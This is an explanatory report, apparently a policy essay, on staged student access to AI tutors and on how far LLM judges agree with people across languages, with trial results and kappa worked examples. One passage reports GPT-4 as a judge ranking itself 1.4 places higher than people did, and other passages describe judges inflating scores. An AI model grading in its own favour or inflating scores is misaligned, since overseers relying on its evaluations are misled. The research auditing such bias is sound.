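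Taleemabad now also offers Lesson Genie, a WhatsApp assistant in Urdu and English. According to EdTech Hub's *Behind the Screen*, teachers helped design it and can get a plan as soon as they need one. This should ease the complaints about pacing. But if the assistant writes a new plan for each request, no curator can read it first, and the teacher is again the only person checking it, with perhaps a few minutes before class.

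## When should students use the model directly?

A ministry that has given a model to its teachers can extend access to students in steps. At first, the model can advise a tutor, and only the tutor talks to the student. Next, it can draft messages that a tutor approves one by one. A teacher can then lead a class in which students chat with the model. Finally, students can use it alone, with an adult reviewing some of the conversations later. Each step takes less adult time per student and lets more text reach students before anyone has checked it.

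### The model advises a tutor

Stanford University's Tutor CoPilot is a button in the chat window that a tutor uses to teach a child maths. When the tutor clicks it, the software removes names, sends the latest messages to a language model and shows three possible replies. The tutor can send one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all, and the child sees only what the tutor sends.

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested the button with 783 tutors at an American company, giving it to about half of them at random. The tutors' 1,013 pupils were in grades 3 to 6 and below the expected level in maths, and two-thirds came from low-income families. Pupils passed the short end-of-lesson quiz in 66% of sessions when the tutor had the button and 62% when the tutor didn't. Among the company's lower-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the button and 56% without.

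This is a good return on about $20 per tutor per year, especially as tutors clicked the button only about once per session. But passing a quiz at the end of a lesson doesn't show lasting learning. Wang and colleagues found no significant gain on the year-end test, which they had planned to use as their main measure. They were unlikely to find one, because the trial lasted about seven weeks and pupils moved between tutors with and without the button. Some tutors also found the suggestions "too smart" for the child's grade and had to simplify them, which nobody would have done for a child using the model alone.

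### A tutor approves each message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 on Eedi, a British maths platform used in class. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a question wrong, a chat opened with one of 17 experienced teachers. In some chats, chosen at random, the teacher wrote the messages. In the others, LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, drafted each message, and the teacher approved, edited or replaced it.

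The teachers sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those where they edited only a character or two, usually to remove or change an emoji. Few edits corrected the maths. In 44% of edits, the teachers adjusted the pace, often because the model kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience. Another fifth changed the tone.

Google and Eedi report five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts, but they looked for errors only in the 926 drafts that teachers had edited or rewritten. They would not have counted a mistake that a teacher approved. Five is therefore a minimum, and the true number could be higher if automation bias led teachers to approve drafts with errors.

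Pupils learned about as much from the supervised model as from a teacher alone. After a chat with the model, 93% answered the same question correctly, compared with 91% after a chat with a teacher and 65% after reading only a written hint. On the first question of the next topic, 66% of the model group answered correctly, compared with 61% of the teacher group and 56% of the hint group. The model's lead of 5.5 percentage points over teachers on that question is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

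Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* takes these results to suggest that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". That goes too far, because teachers had vetted every message and changed a quarter of them. The model also had an easier task than most chatbots, since Eedi gave it the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.

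It is also unclear how much teacher time this arrangement saves. Most of the teachers said its most useful feature was letting them support several pupils at once, but the trial could not measure the time saved because they switched between supervising and tutoring in the same lesson. Schools that can't find a maths teacher may also be unable to find one who can be on call to approve messages.

### A teacher leads the class

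When students chat with the model in class, they read its replies before any adult does. The teacher chooses the topic and opening prompt, walks around the room and leads a discussion afterwards, but she can't check most of the replies. In Google DeepMind's trial in Sierra Leone, the average class had about 37 students working in pairs, which would mean about 18 conversations at once.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms at 12 government-supported schools. For eight weeks, half of the classrooms used Gemini in half of their maths lessons, while the others kept their usual lessons. Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

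Pupils in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. This estimate is uncertain, with a wide range of 0.03 to 0.49. The gain also depended heavily on pupils' first scores, growing by 0.195 for each standard deviation higher a pupil started. If that relationship is a straight line, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. Teachers mentioned gaps in reading and digital skills, which would hold back the pupils who most need help.

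*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria. The researchers held a lottery among first-year senior secondary students in nine public schools, and the winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions. Students worked on English in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which was then a free chatbot based on GPT-4. After three days of training, teachers gave the opening prompt and kept students on task but did not teach the lesson.

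Students who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test. This overstates how much English they learned, because the test also covered AI and digital skills, which students pick up by using a chatbot. The gain in English was 0.23. More convincingly, the winners also scored 0.21 higher on the school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year's work. Girls, stronger students and better-off students gained most.

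The two programmes are the best evidence that students in poorly resourced schools can benefit from talking to a model themselves. But the Nigerian students also got up to 18 extra hours of English, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the additional study. In Sierra Leone, Gemini replaced ordinary lessons, which makes that comparison fairer. Because the Nigerian course taught English, it provides little evidence of how well a model would teach in a Nigerian language.

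### Students use the model alone

Results are more mixed when students decide what to ask and when. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor built into the Khan Academy practice website, over two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in maths used it in small remedial groups. A teacher was present, but the pupils chose whether to consult the tutor, which gave hints instead of answers.

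Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year compared with pupils in the usual remedial sessions. Similar amounts of practice on Khan Academy without the AI tutor have produced similar gains, so Khanmigo may have contributed little. Most pupils hardly used it. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Use was also low in a Stanford study described by LA School Report, in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and five in another, although schools expected an hour.

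Access to an AI tutor seems to have harmed students' performance at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 30 instructors a GPT-4o-based assistant that drew on their own course materials. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Students with the assistant also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

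Grades are an imperfect measure of learning, and lower participation would have reduced them directly if they gave credit for those online activities. Even so, the losses were more than twice as large among students who were the first in their family to attend university. These students tend to have fewer people to turn to for help.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found the opposite among 7,200 students. Instructors designed the AI activities for their own classes, including practice tutors, coaches that asked questions and role-play exercises. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations on exams taken without AI. Li and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier studies to instructors' knowledge of their own classes. That is plausible, but Maryland's instructors also chose the course materials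 and could switch between direct answers and tutoring. The difference may come from giving students a planned exercise instead of an assistant they can consult at will, though neither trial tested this.

A trial in eleven schools in Ghana was also encouraging. Pupils had two sessions a week with Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, and gained about 0.36 standard deviations (Henkel and colleagues, 2024, cited by Oreopoulos and Low). De Simone and colleagues describe this as independent study, so underserved pupils can evidently learn from a model without a teacher leading, at least when the school sets aside the time. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, but people preparing for graduate school are probably much better than most schoolchildren at studying alone.

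### Comparisons that are missing

| Arrangement | Trial | Comparison | Main result | Underserved students? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model advises a tutor | Tutor CoPilot, US | Tutors without it | Quiz passes 66%, against 62% | Yes, mostly low-income |
| Tutor approves each message | LearnLM and Eedi, UK | Tutors alone; written hints | Next topic 66%, against 61% and 56% | Not a focus of the trial |
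| Teacher leads the class | Gemini, Sierra Leone | Usual maths lessons | +0.26 SD | Yes |
| Teacher leads the class | Copilot, Nigeria | Students who lost the lottery | +0.23 SD in English | Yes |
| Students choose when to ask | Khanmigo, Tennessee | Usual remedial sessions | +0.06 to 0.08 SD | Behind in maths |
| Students choose when to ask | Course assistant, Maryland | Same course without it | −0.37 SD in grades | In part; first-generation students lost most |

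The trials in the table can't show how much learning or safety is lost when a programme removes a layer of supervision, so they don't establish that students need a teacher in charge. They differ in country, age, subject, model and test, and each compares one arrangement with ordinary teaching or tutoring. None randomly assigned some students to a tutor who approves messages and others to a teacher who leads the class, or some to a teacher-led class and others to use the model alone.

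Adding an adult doesn't always help, either. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Robinson and colleagues (2026) in which human tutors encouraged children in American elementary schools to use a reading platform. The children used it more, but their reading did not improve.

Eedi could run one of the missing comparisons fairly easily by sending a random share of LearnLM's drafts without approval on topics where teachers rarely change the drafts. In Sierra Leone, researchers could give two sets of classes the same tablets and the same amount of time with Gemini, and have a teacher lead the activity in only one set.

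### Estonia trained its teachers first

Estonia's AI Leap is a national programme for upper secondary schools. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, teachers received free premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in August 2025, and schools set up groups to compare methods. Students in grades 10 and 11 got access in late January 2026, after a test with about 900 of them. Teachers got access first partly because schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until December 2025.

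The students' version is a modified ChatGPT that asks questions before it helps. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* reports that if a student asks about the chemical properties of metals, the chatbot asks what she already knows. The developers test it against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes. The chatbot can also recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the student to support services.

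By March 2026, 71% of teachers had activated their accounts. The rest had not, even though their students already had access. About 7,700 of the 20,000 students had activated theirs, and just under half of those used the app each week, so fewer than one in five of all students were weekly users.

There are no results on learning yet. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI, and Apolitical expected the trial's findings later in 2026. Meanwhile, AI Leap has grown. It had planned from the outset to add a new year group in autumn 2026, and in November the EU's education network, Eurydice, announced an expansion across general and vocational education. Estonia prepared its teachers well, but it widened access on a timetable, whereas a staged rollout would have made the expansion depend on the trial's results.

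### Conditions for opening the next stage

A programme can avoid this by deciding in advance what results would justify giving students more direct access. It should measure errors separately in every language its students use. Shiksha Copilot's curators changed far more in the Kannada plans than in the English ones, and an average across both languages would have hidden the difference. Teachers who work in each language could grade a random sample of the model's messages, including those that tutors approved.

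Suppose the limit for a teacher-led class is one misleading message in 100. If graders read 1,000 messages and find no more than four misleading ones, the programme can be fairly confident that the true rate is below the limit. Grading them takes under six hours at 20 seconds a message. But the Sierra Leone chats averaged about 15 messages, and if half came from Gemini, an error rate of 1% would put a mistake in about one conversation in 13. A class discussion might catch some of these mistakes. For students working alone, a limit of one in 1,000 seems better. To show that the model meets it, graders would need to read about 3,000 messages and find no misleading ones, which would take 17 hours per language. The programme should repeat the test whenever the model changes, as Gemini did partway through the Sierra Leone trial.

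Students should also take a test without the model, because good work with its help may not last. Li and colleagues randomly chose which classes started at once and which waited a term, and used supervised exams that allowed no AI. A ministry that can't reach every school at once could do the same at little extra cost.

Such a test needs many classrooms. The Sierra Leone estimate, based on 48 classrooms, had a margin of error of about 0.23 standard deviations. Reducing that to 0.1 would take roughly 250 similar classrooms. A small pilot can therefore detect a large loss but can't rule out a modest one. The programme should also report results separately for the weakest third of students, and hold back on direct use if they fall behind, even if the average rises.

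Less supervision is unlikely to help if most students rarely ask the tutor anything, as in Tennessee. Teachers may be able to raise use by assigning the work. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an AI maths tutor in Arizona. Teachers chose the problems, and half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two a week. Those pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used the tutor less or not at all, though greater motivation may explain the difference.

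Finally, students need a way to report harm in their own language, with an option that doesn't require typing. A named adult should receive the reports and have the authority to suspend access. A low number of reports isn't reassuring by itself, because students may not recognise a wrong answer or may be afraid to complain. Staff can test the system by submitting trial reports and messages that suggest distress, then counting how many reach the right person within a day. If some don't, the school isn't ready to let students use the model alone.

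### Students who already use public chatbots

The obvious objection to delaying access is that students won't wait. Before AI Leap began, surveys found that between 64% and 90% of Estonian students used commercial chatbots for schoolwork. Delaying a supervised version may therefore only prolong their use of unsupervised ones.

This objection is serious because the public version may be worse for learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. Students who had a version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this loss. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a study of 26,000 Chinese students. The study compared students who used AI for homework with those who didn't, and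 the two groups may have differed in other ways.

However, a school's own version doesn't necessarily replace the public one. Fewer than a fifth of AI Leap's students were using its app each week by March, and the others may well have stayed with the chatbots they knew. The school's version also isn't necessarily better than what students already have. Maryland's undergraduates could presumably use public chatbots whether or not their instructor had the course assistant, yet grades were lower in the classes that had it. A school's endorsement may also lead students to trust the answers more.

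Where public chatbots are already common, the best response is to shorten the early stages. Programmes can start teacher-led classes without first trying to approve every message, which few schools have the staff to do. Teachers in Sierra Leone and Nigeria needed only one to three days of training, and these classes can also teach students to question the answers they get from chatbots at home. Unsupervised access to the school's version can wait until the error checks and exam results are in. The objection is much weaker where few students have a phone or an internet connection, because the school's version would expose most of them to a model's mistakes for the first time.

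## In which languages and on which dimensions can a model judge another model's answers?

Grading enough messages by hand to test a model takes many hours in every language, so developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. Its grades are useful only if they resemble those of people who know the language and the subject.

In direct assessment, the developer sends the judge a question, an answer and a rubric that explains what each score means, and the judge returns a score, usually with a sentence of justification. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. A good rubric has a separate score for each dimension, because a fluent Kannada answer can still give the wrong dose.

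### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest test of a judge, counting how often it agrees with a person, is misleading when most answers are good. Suppose a doctor and a model each accept or reject the same 100 answers.

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Doctor rejects | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, which sounds respectable. But the doctor accepts 80% of answers and the model 90%, so by chance alone both would accept 72% (0.8 × 0.9) and both would reject 2% (0.2 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 74%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two raters achieve:

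κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C), where P is the observed share of agreement and C is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.23. This low value is fair because the model accepted 15 of the 20 answers that the doctor rejected.

This version, Cohen's kappa, compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa handles more. Both can understate agreement when nearly all the scores are the same. If the doctor and the model each reject one answer in 100, but not the same one, they agree on 98% and kappa is slightly below zero. Knowing how well people agree with each other also helps, since a model can't match several people who disagree.

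### GPT-4's generous marks

Sunayana Sitaram, who discussed LLM judges on the 2024 panel, co-wrote three early studies of GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 is now old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023), Hada, Gumma and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with more than 20,000 human judgements of texts in English and eight other languages, including Chinese, Czech and Japanese. GPT-4 gave most texts the top mark, and agreement was high because people often did too. But in Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, GPT-4 almost never gave a lower mark, even when the native speakers disagreed with each other.

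Hada and colleagues also shuffled a tenth of the words in each text and had GPT-4 score how acceptable it would sound to a native speaker. For Chinese and Japanese documents written from a short prompt, the shuffling never lowered the score. The fairly flexible word order of these languages may explain part of this. Still, both have plenty of digital text, so inflated scores aren't only a problem in low-resource languages.

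Most texts in that study were good, so it was a weak test of whether GPT-4 could recognise bad ones. For *METAL*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,000 summaries of news articles in ten languages, with about half the summaries deliberately bad. Three native speakers rated each summary. The researchers used F1, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how closely GPT-4's ratings agreed with the speakers' ratings.

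On linguistic acceptability, GPT-4 with detailed instructions had an agreement score of 0.22 with people in Bengali, while people scored 0.81 with each other. It also did poorly in Japanese (0.47, against 0.95) but came close to people in Swahili (0.76, against 0.82). The amount of digital text in a language is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model will judge it. GPT-4 was much better at spotting hallucinations, scoring 0.72 in Bengali and at least 0.85 in the other nine languages. It could compare the summary with the original article, which probably made this easier.

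The researchers also compared the judges' reasons with the native speakers' comments in some cases where the scores differed. PaLM2, an older Google model, gave an Arabic summary full marks for linguistic acceptability but wrote that the summary "lacks natural rhythm and intonation". It marked down a Chinese summary for adding no new information, though a summary isn't supposed to add any. So a fluent justification is poor evidence that the score is right.

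People also made mistakes. One Hindi summary said a president had praised a violent incident that, according to the article, the president had condemned. All three native speakers gave it full marks for task quality, although one commented that the quality was very bad. GPT-4 and PaLM2 gave it zero, which seems right.

### Better at ranking models than at scoring answers

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) made a much larger comparison, covering 30 models and ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Kannada question asked why film actors don't rise in Karnataka's politics as they do in neighbouring states. Workers at Karya, a data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities, made about 90,000 judgements on their phones, three for each item. GPT-4 judged the same 30,000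 items. An automatic judge is appealing because each worker spent about five minutes on an item, which added up to some 7,600 hours.

| Kappa | Pairwise: between people | Pairwise: people and GPT-4 | Direct: between people | Direct: people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Other | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

In pairwise comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. In direct assessment, it agreed with them much less, especially on cultural prompts. The figures probably overstate GPT-4's agreement a little, because Watts and colleagues compared it with the combined verdict of three workers, which is steadier than one worker's.

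They also used the verdicts to rank the models in each language. They compared GPT-4's rankings with the workers' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Language | Tau, direct | Tau, pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Marathi | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gujarati | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Hindi | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Malayalam | 0.66 | 0.82 |
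| Tamil | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Kannada | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Punjabi | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Odia | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Bengali | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Marathi was among the languages where GPT-4 agreed least with the workers on individual pairs of answers. Yet its Marathi ranking had a tau of 0.82, which means it put about 91% of the pairs of models in the same order as the workers did. Each Marathi model took part in at least 220 comparisons, so errors for and against it could cancel out. GPT-4 also declared fewer ties than the workers. Picking a winner where people see a tie lowers kappa but hardly changes the ranking if the extra wins are spread evenly across the models.

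A judge can also inflate scores without changing the ranking, for example by adding one point to every answer. Something like this may have happened in Telugu, where GPT-4's direct scores produced the ranking closest to the workers', although its agreement with them on individual answers was low in every language. The models also differed widely in quality. Small ones without extra training in Indian languages came last everywhere, so part of the order was easy to get right.

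Errors don't cancel out if they favour particular models. In Bengali, GPT-4's direct scores ordered only about 71% of pairs as the workers did, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4 also ranked itself 1.4 places higher on average than people did. A developer choosing a model for Marathi could reasonably have used GPT-4's ranking, but a hospital could not have relied on its scores to decide whether a particular reply was safe to send.

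Pairwise comparison is easier because the judge needs no absolute standard, and most of the workers found it easier. But it can hide that both answers are bad. When the workers had marked both answers in a pair as hallucinated, GPT-4 picked a winner in 87% of cases, while people did so in 53%. Picking one can be reasonable, since one false answer can be more useful than another. But Watts and colleagues found that confident hallucinations misled GPT-4 more easily than they misled people, and that GPT-4 sometimes picked a winner when both answers were gibberish.

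### Consistent is not the same as correct

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges give the same verdict when only the language changes. Five models graded parallel translations of questions with correct answers, covering 25 languages in all. The average kappa across languages was about 0.3, and agreement was lowest for low-resource languages. On maths questions, the kappa between Telugu and English verdicts from Llama-3.3, an open model from Meta, was 0.002. Neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

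That 0.3 measures only how well a judge agrees with itself across languages, though it is often quoted as a measure of how far judges can be trusted. It is also hard to interpret because every answer in the test was correct. GPT-3.5 rightly accepted almost 98% of the answers in one reading test, yet its kappa there was only 0.14 because its few errors fell on different questions in different languages. With only correct answers, Fu and Liu could not test whether the judges would catch a wrong one.

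*When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports similar kappas for its basic judge, from 0.20 to 0.55 on six sets of questions, and adds that a judge can be consistent but wrong. For example, in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-generated stories in five African communities, the judge marked mostly the same passages on repeated runs, with an average F1 of 0.78. But its marks rarely matched people's exactly, with an exact-match F1 of 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in Xhosa. People often disagreed with each other about the passages too, so part of the gap comes from the difficulty of the task.

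### What newer judges can and can't grade

The most useful update reuses Pariksha's human labels. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, grade 1,182 of the answers in eight languages. They compared each model with one person at a time, which removes the advantage GPT-4 had in the original study. The figures are correlations, where 1 is perfect.

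| Dimension | Between people | Judge and person | Between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The judges came close to human agreement on task quality (whether an answer does what the question asked), and the best judge reached it. They did much worse on language and hallucinations. A judge that misses awkward wording might well have passed many of the Kannada lesson plans that Shiksha Copilot's curators had to correct.

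The model judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but partly for different reasons, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that averaging any number of these judges would not match a human rater on linguistic acceptability or hallucinations.

The result on hallucinations seems to contradict *METAL*, where GPT-4 detected them well. The results probably differ because the *METAL* judges had the source article, while Pariksha's questions came without a source and the workers had to search the web. A judge may therefore be able to check whether a chatbot's reply follows from the passage it retrieved from a knowledge base, but not whether the passage is right.

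Health advice without such a source is harder to judge. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested 14 judges on answers to community-health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Across clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, the judges' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's. GPT-5.5, one of the newest judges, reached 0.12. When choosing between two answers, the judges had a kappa of 0.45 with each other and 0.13 with people. Erratic human labels would also produce low figures, but nobody can calculate how well the 15 annotators agreed because the data don't identify who gave which label. Even so, this test comes closest to the work of CataractBot or ASHABot, and its results don't support leaving the grading to a model.

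Cultural knowledge also remains difficult for models to judge. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with a native-speaking linguist as judges of 1,238 answers about Igbo customs, proverbs and food. Agreement (kappa) was 0.83 for linguistic quality but only about 0.11 for cultural accuracy. On whether an answer suited the situation, Gemini put the answers in nearly the same order as the linguist (a rank correlation of 0.88), but its scores averaged 0.79 points higher on a scale of 0 to 2, so kappa was only 0.26.

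The contrast between language and culture is probably real, since Pariksha found something similar, but the Igbo figures make it look too large. A third of the answers came from prompts entirely in English. Some small models repeated themselves endlessly when given Igbo, which made their linguistic quality easy to grade. Very few answers were culturally correct, and such lopsided scores lower kappa. The study also had only one human rater and used an older model as the judge.

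Newer judges do best on narrow questions with a clear answer. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Gemma 4, an open Google model, labeled replies to harmful and harmless requests as refusals or non-refusals. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, agreed with Gemma almost perfectly on 7,200 replies. Native speakers of five Indian languages checked 320 of Gemma's labels in each language and nearly always agreed, except in Telugu, where they rejected 68. Four prompts accounted for 46 of those, so the problem may be limited to certain kinds of reply. The reviewers saw Gemma's label before they decided, so automation bias may have raised agreement in all five languages.

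Older judges could often recognize refusals too. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and two open models matched people's labels of refusal or compliance in more than 85% of cases in most languages, but did worse in Igbo. A judge that works well in a language on one dimension may fail on another. For example, judges were weak on refusals in Telugu, but in the retest of Pariksha, Telugu was the language where judges agreed with people about as well as with each other.

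### Judges that are too generous or too strict

Some newer judges still inflate their scores. In *IndicTalk* (Gawande and Singh, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, rated AI-generated conversations that mix English with one of nine Indian languages. Half of the language varieties used the native script and half used Roman letters, as many Indians do when texting. People's average rating fell from about 3.9 out of 5 in native script to 3.4 in Roman letters, while Gemini's fell only from 4.3 to 4.2. For Kannada in Roman letters, the two judges gave 4.10 and 3.86, while people gave 3.0.

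People rated only ten conversations per variety, while the judges rated 500, and only the people were told to be strict. That could explain why their scores were lower overall, but not why they saw a drop in quality that Gemini missed. A WhatsApp service that tests its judge only in native script could therefore misjudge how well it handles the messages people actually send.

By contrast, in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language tutoring in ten African languages, GPT-5.2 scored most dimensions lower than native speakers did, with the largest gaps in teaching effectiveness and linguistic accuracy. A newer judge therefore doesn't necessarily overrate answers as GPT-4 did, and a correction worked out for one judge and language may make scores less accurate for another.

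A model judge can agree with a native speaker on most answers and still miss differences that matter to that speaker. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judged whether English and Swahili outputs meant the same thing, and it matched a native-speaking annotator 95% of the time. But it treated "they're still learning" as equivalent to a Swahili phrase meaning "it is just childishness". The annotator found the Swahili phrase harsher, and a teacher would probably care about the difference.

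Model judges need less proficiency in a language if they are given only a translation back into English, as in the *M-GATE* benchmark. For that benchmark, Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between the average score of three model judges and that of three people on 300 items. Agreement was no weaker for low-resource languages than for others. Back-translation works for checking whether the meaning survived, but it may turn a rude or clumsy Kannada sentence into good English.

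### The languages that remain unchecked

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language technology research. Its search, which ended in November 2025, found 650 papers on LLM judges, but only 33 that used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. That language was sometimes English, as with a judge built for conversations in five languages. Eight papers reported no check, including one that used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and another that used three models to score answers in Yoruba.

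Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba were the only sub-Saharan African languages in the 33 papers. None of the papers covered an Indigenous language of the Americas or a language of the Pacific Islands. More recent studies have added Igbo, Hausa, Xhosa, Amharic and Somali, among others, though some of their checks are small. *AFRILANGTUTOR*, for example, used 100 samples in its comparison.

Researchers have paid more attention to India, but mostly to its largest languages. Gondi is not among Pariksha's ten languages or *IndicTalk*'s nine. A developer who wants to use a model to judge answers in Gondi would first need Gondi speakers to grade some of them.

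## How should evaluation be divided between people and models?

Sunayana Sitaram proposes letting models grade what they grade well and leaving the rest to people, whom she called "the ultimate authority on the evaluation" on a podcast from Microsoft Research India (2024). A team that does this needs evidence of how well the model grades each language and dimension being evaluated, because a model that grades Kannada answers well for relevance may grade them badly for wording.

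### A table of languages and dimensions

The team can start with a table that has a row for each language and a column for each dimension. If people write Kannada in both Kannada script and Roman letters, each form gets its own row. For every cell, the judge and two people who know the language grade the same random sample of real answers. If the sample contains few bad answers, the team should add some so it can tell whether the judge catches them. It should leave these extra answers out when it estimates how good the chatbot is.

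The table below uses invented figures to show how a hospital might divide the work. Each figure is the kappa between the judge and a person, and the hospital requires at least 0.6.

| Language | Follows the source passage | Natural wording | Medical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.72: model, with sampled human checks | 0.41: people | 0.66: both |
| Kannada | 0.68: model, with sampled human checks | 0.33: people | 0.47: people |
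| Gondi | No labels yet: people | No labels yet: people | No labels yet: people |

A model that meets the requirement grades all the answers, and people grade a random sample as a check. If the model doesn't meet it, people grade the answers themselves, usually only a sample because they can't read everything. For medical safety, the hospital has the model and a person grade the same answers even when the model meets the requirement, and a second person settles any disagreement. This saves no labour, but the model and the person may catch different mistakes, as when GPT-4 caught the false Hindi summary in *METAL* that native speakers had passed.

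The organisation responsible for any harm, such as a hospital or education ministry, should set the required level before anyone sees the results. It should take advice from clinicians or teachers and from people who speak the language. A developer has a reason to prefer a low level, because using a model instead of people for an evaluation saves money.

A common requirement is that the judge agree with people as often as people agree with each other. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for patient-facing health assistants, reports that a jury of language models met it. The jury's scores were within one level of a clinician's in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the dimension, while clinicians were within one level of each other in 63% to 93%. But the requirement is easy to meet on dimensions where clinicians often disagree, and the jury's lowest figure was for clinical safety. The hospital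 should therefore also set a fixed minimum rate of agreement. If its own clinicians don't agree with each other that often, the rubric probably needs rewriting before anyone tests a model.

Some criteria can be assigned to people without first testing how well models judge them. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, evaluated 17 models on more than 23,000 questions about health, law, education and finance in 11 Indian languages. People and model judges both scored how well each answer fitted the user's local context, but the researchers did not expect the model judges' scores to be meaningful, because those judges saw only the question and the answer. The researchers also read a sample of answers themselves and found, for example, that a Bengali answer about paying electricity bills recommended payment apps from Bangladesh.

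*HealMed* (2026) gives another reason not to fill in the other cells by how much digital text a language has. It is a set of medical questions in nine languages that 23 physicians and other medical experts reviewed. An LLM judge graded the open-ended answers, and medical experts graded 45 of the same answers in each of three languages. The judge's score was within one point of the experts' for 43 answers in Thai, 40 in Chinese and 29 in Japanese, although Thai has the least digital text of the three. This order may not hold in a larger sample, and the Japanese experts may have been more generous. Even so, a team would have been wrong to trust the judge in Japanese because the language is well resourced.

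No expert checked the judge's scores in Swahili or Zulu, where the models did worst. The judge scored 47% of Swahili answers and 60% of Zulu answers below 3 out of 5. The models probably were weak in these languages, since they also lost 15 percentage points in Swahili and 29 in Zulu on questions with fixed answers, which need no judge. But without human labels, nobody can tell how accurate the 47% and 60% figures are.

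### Whose labels to use

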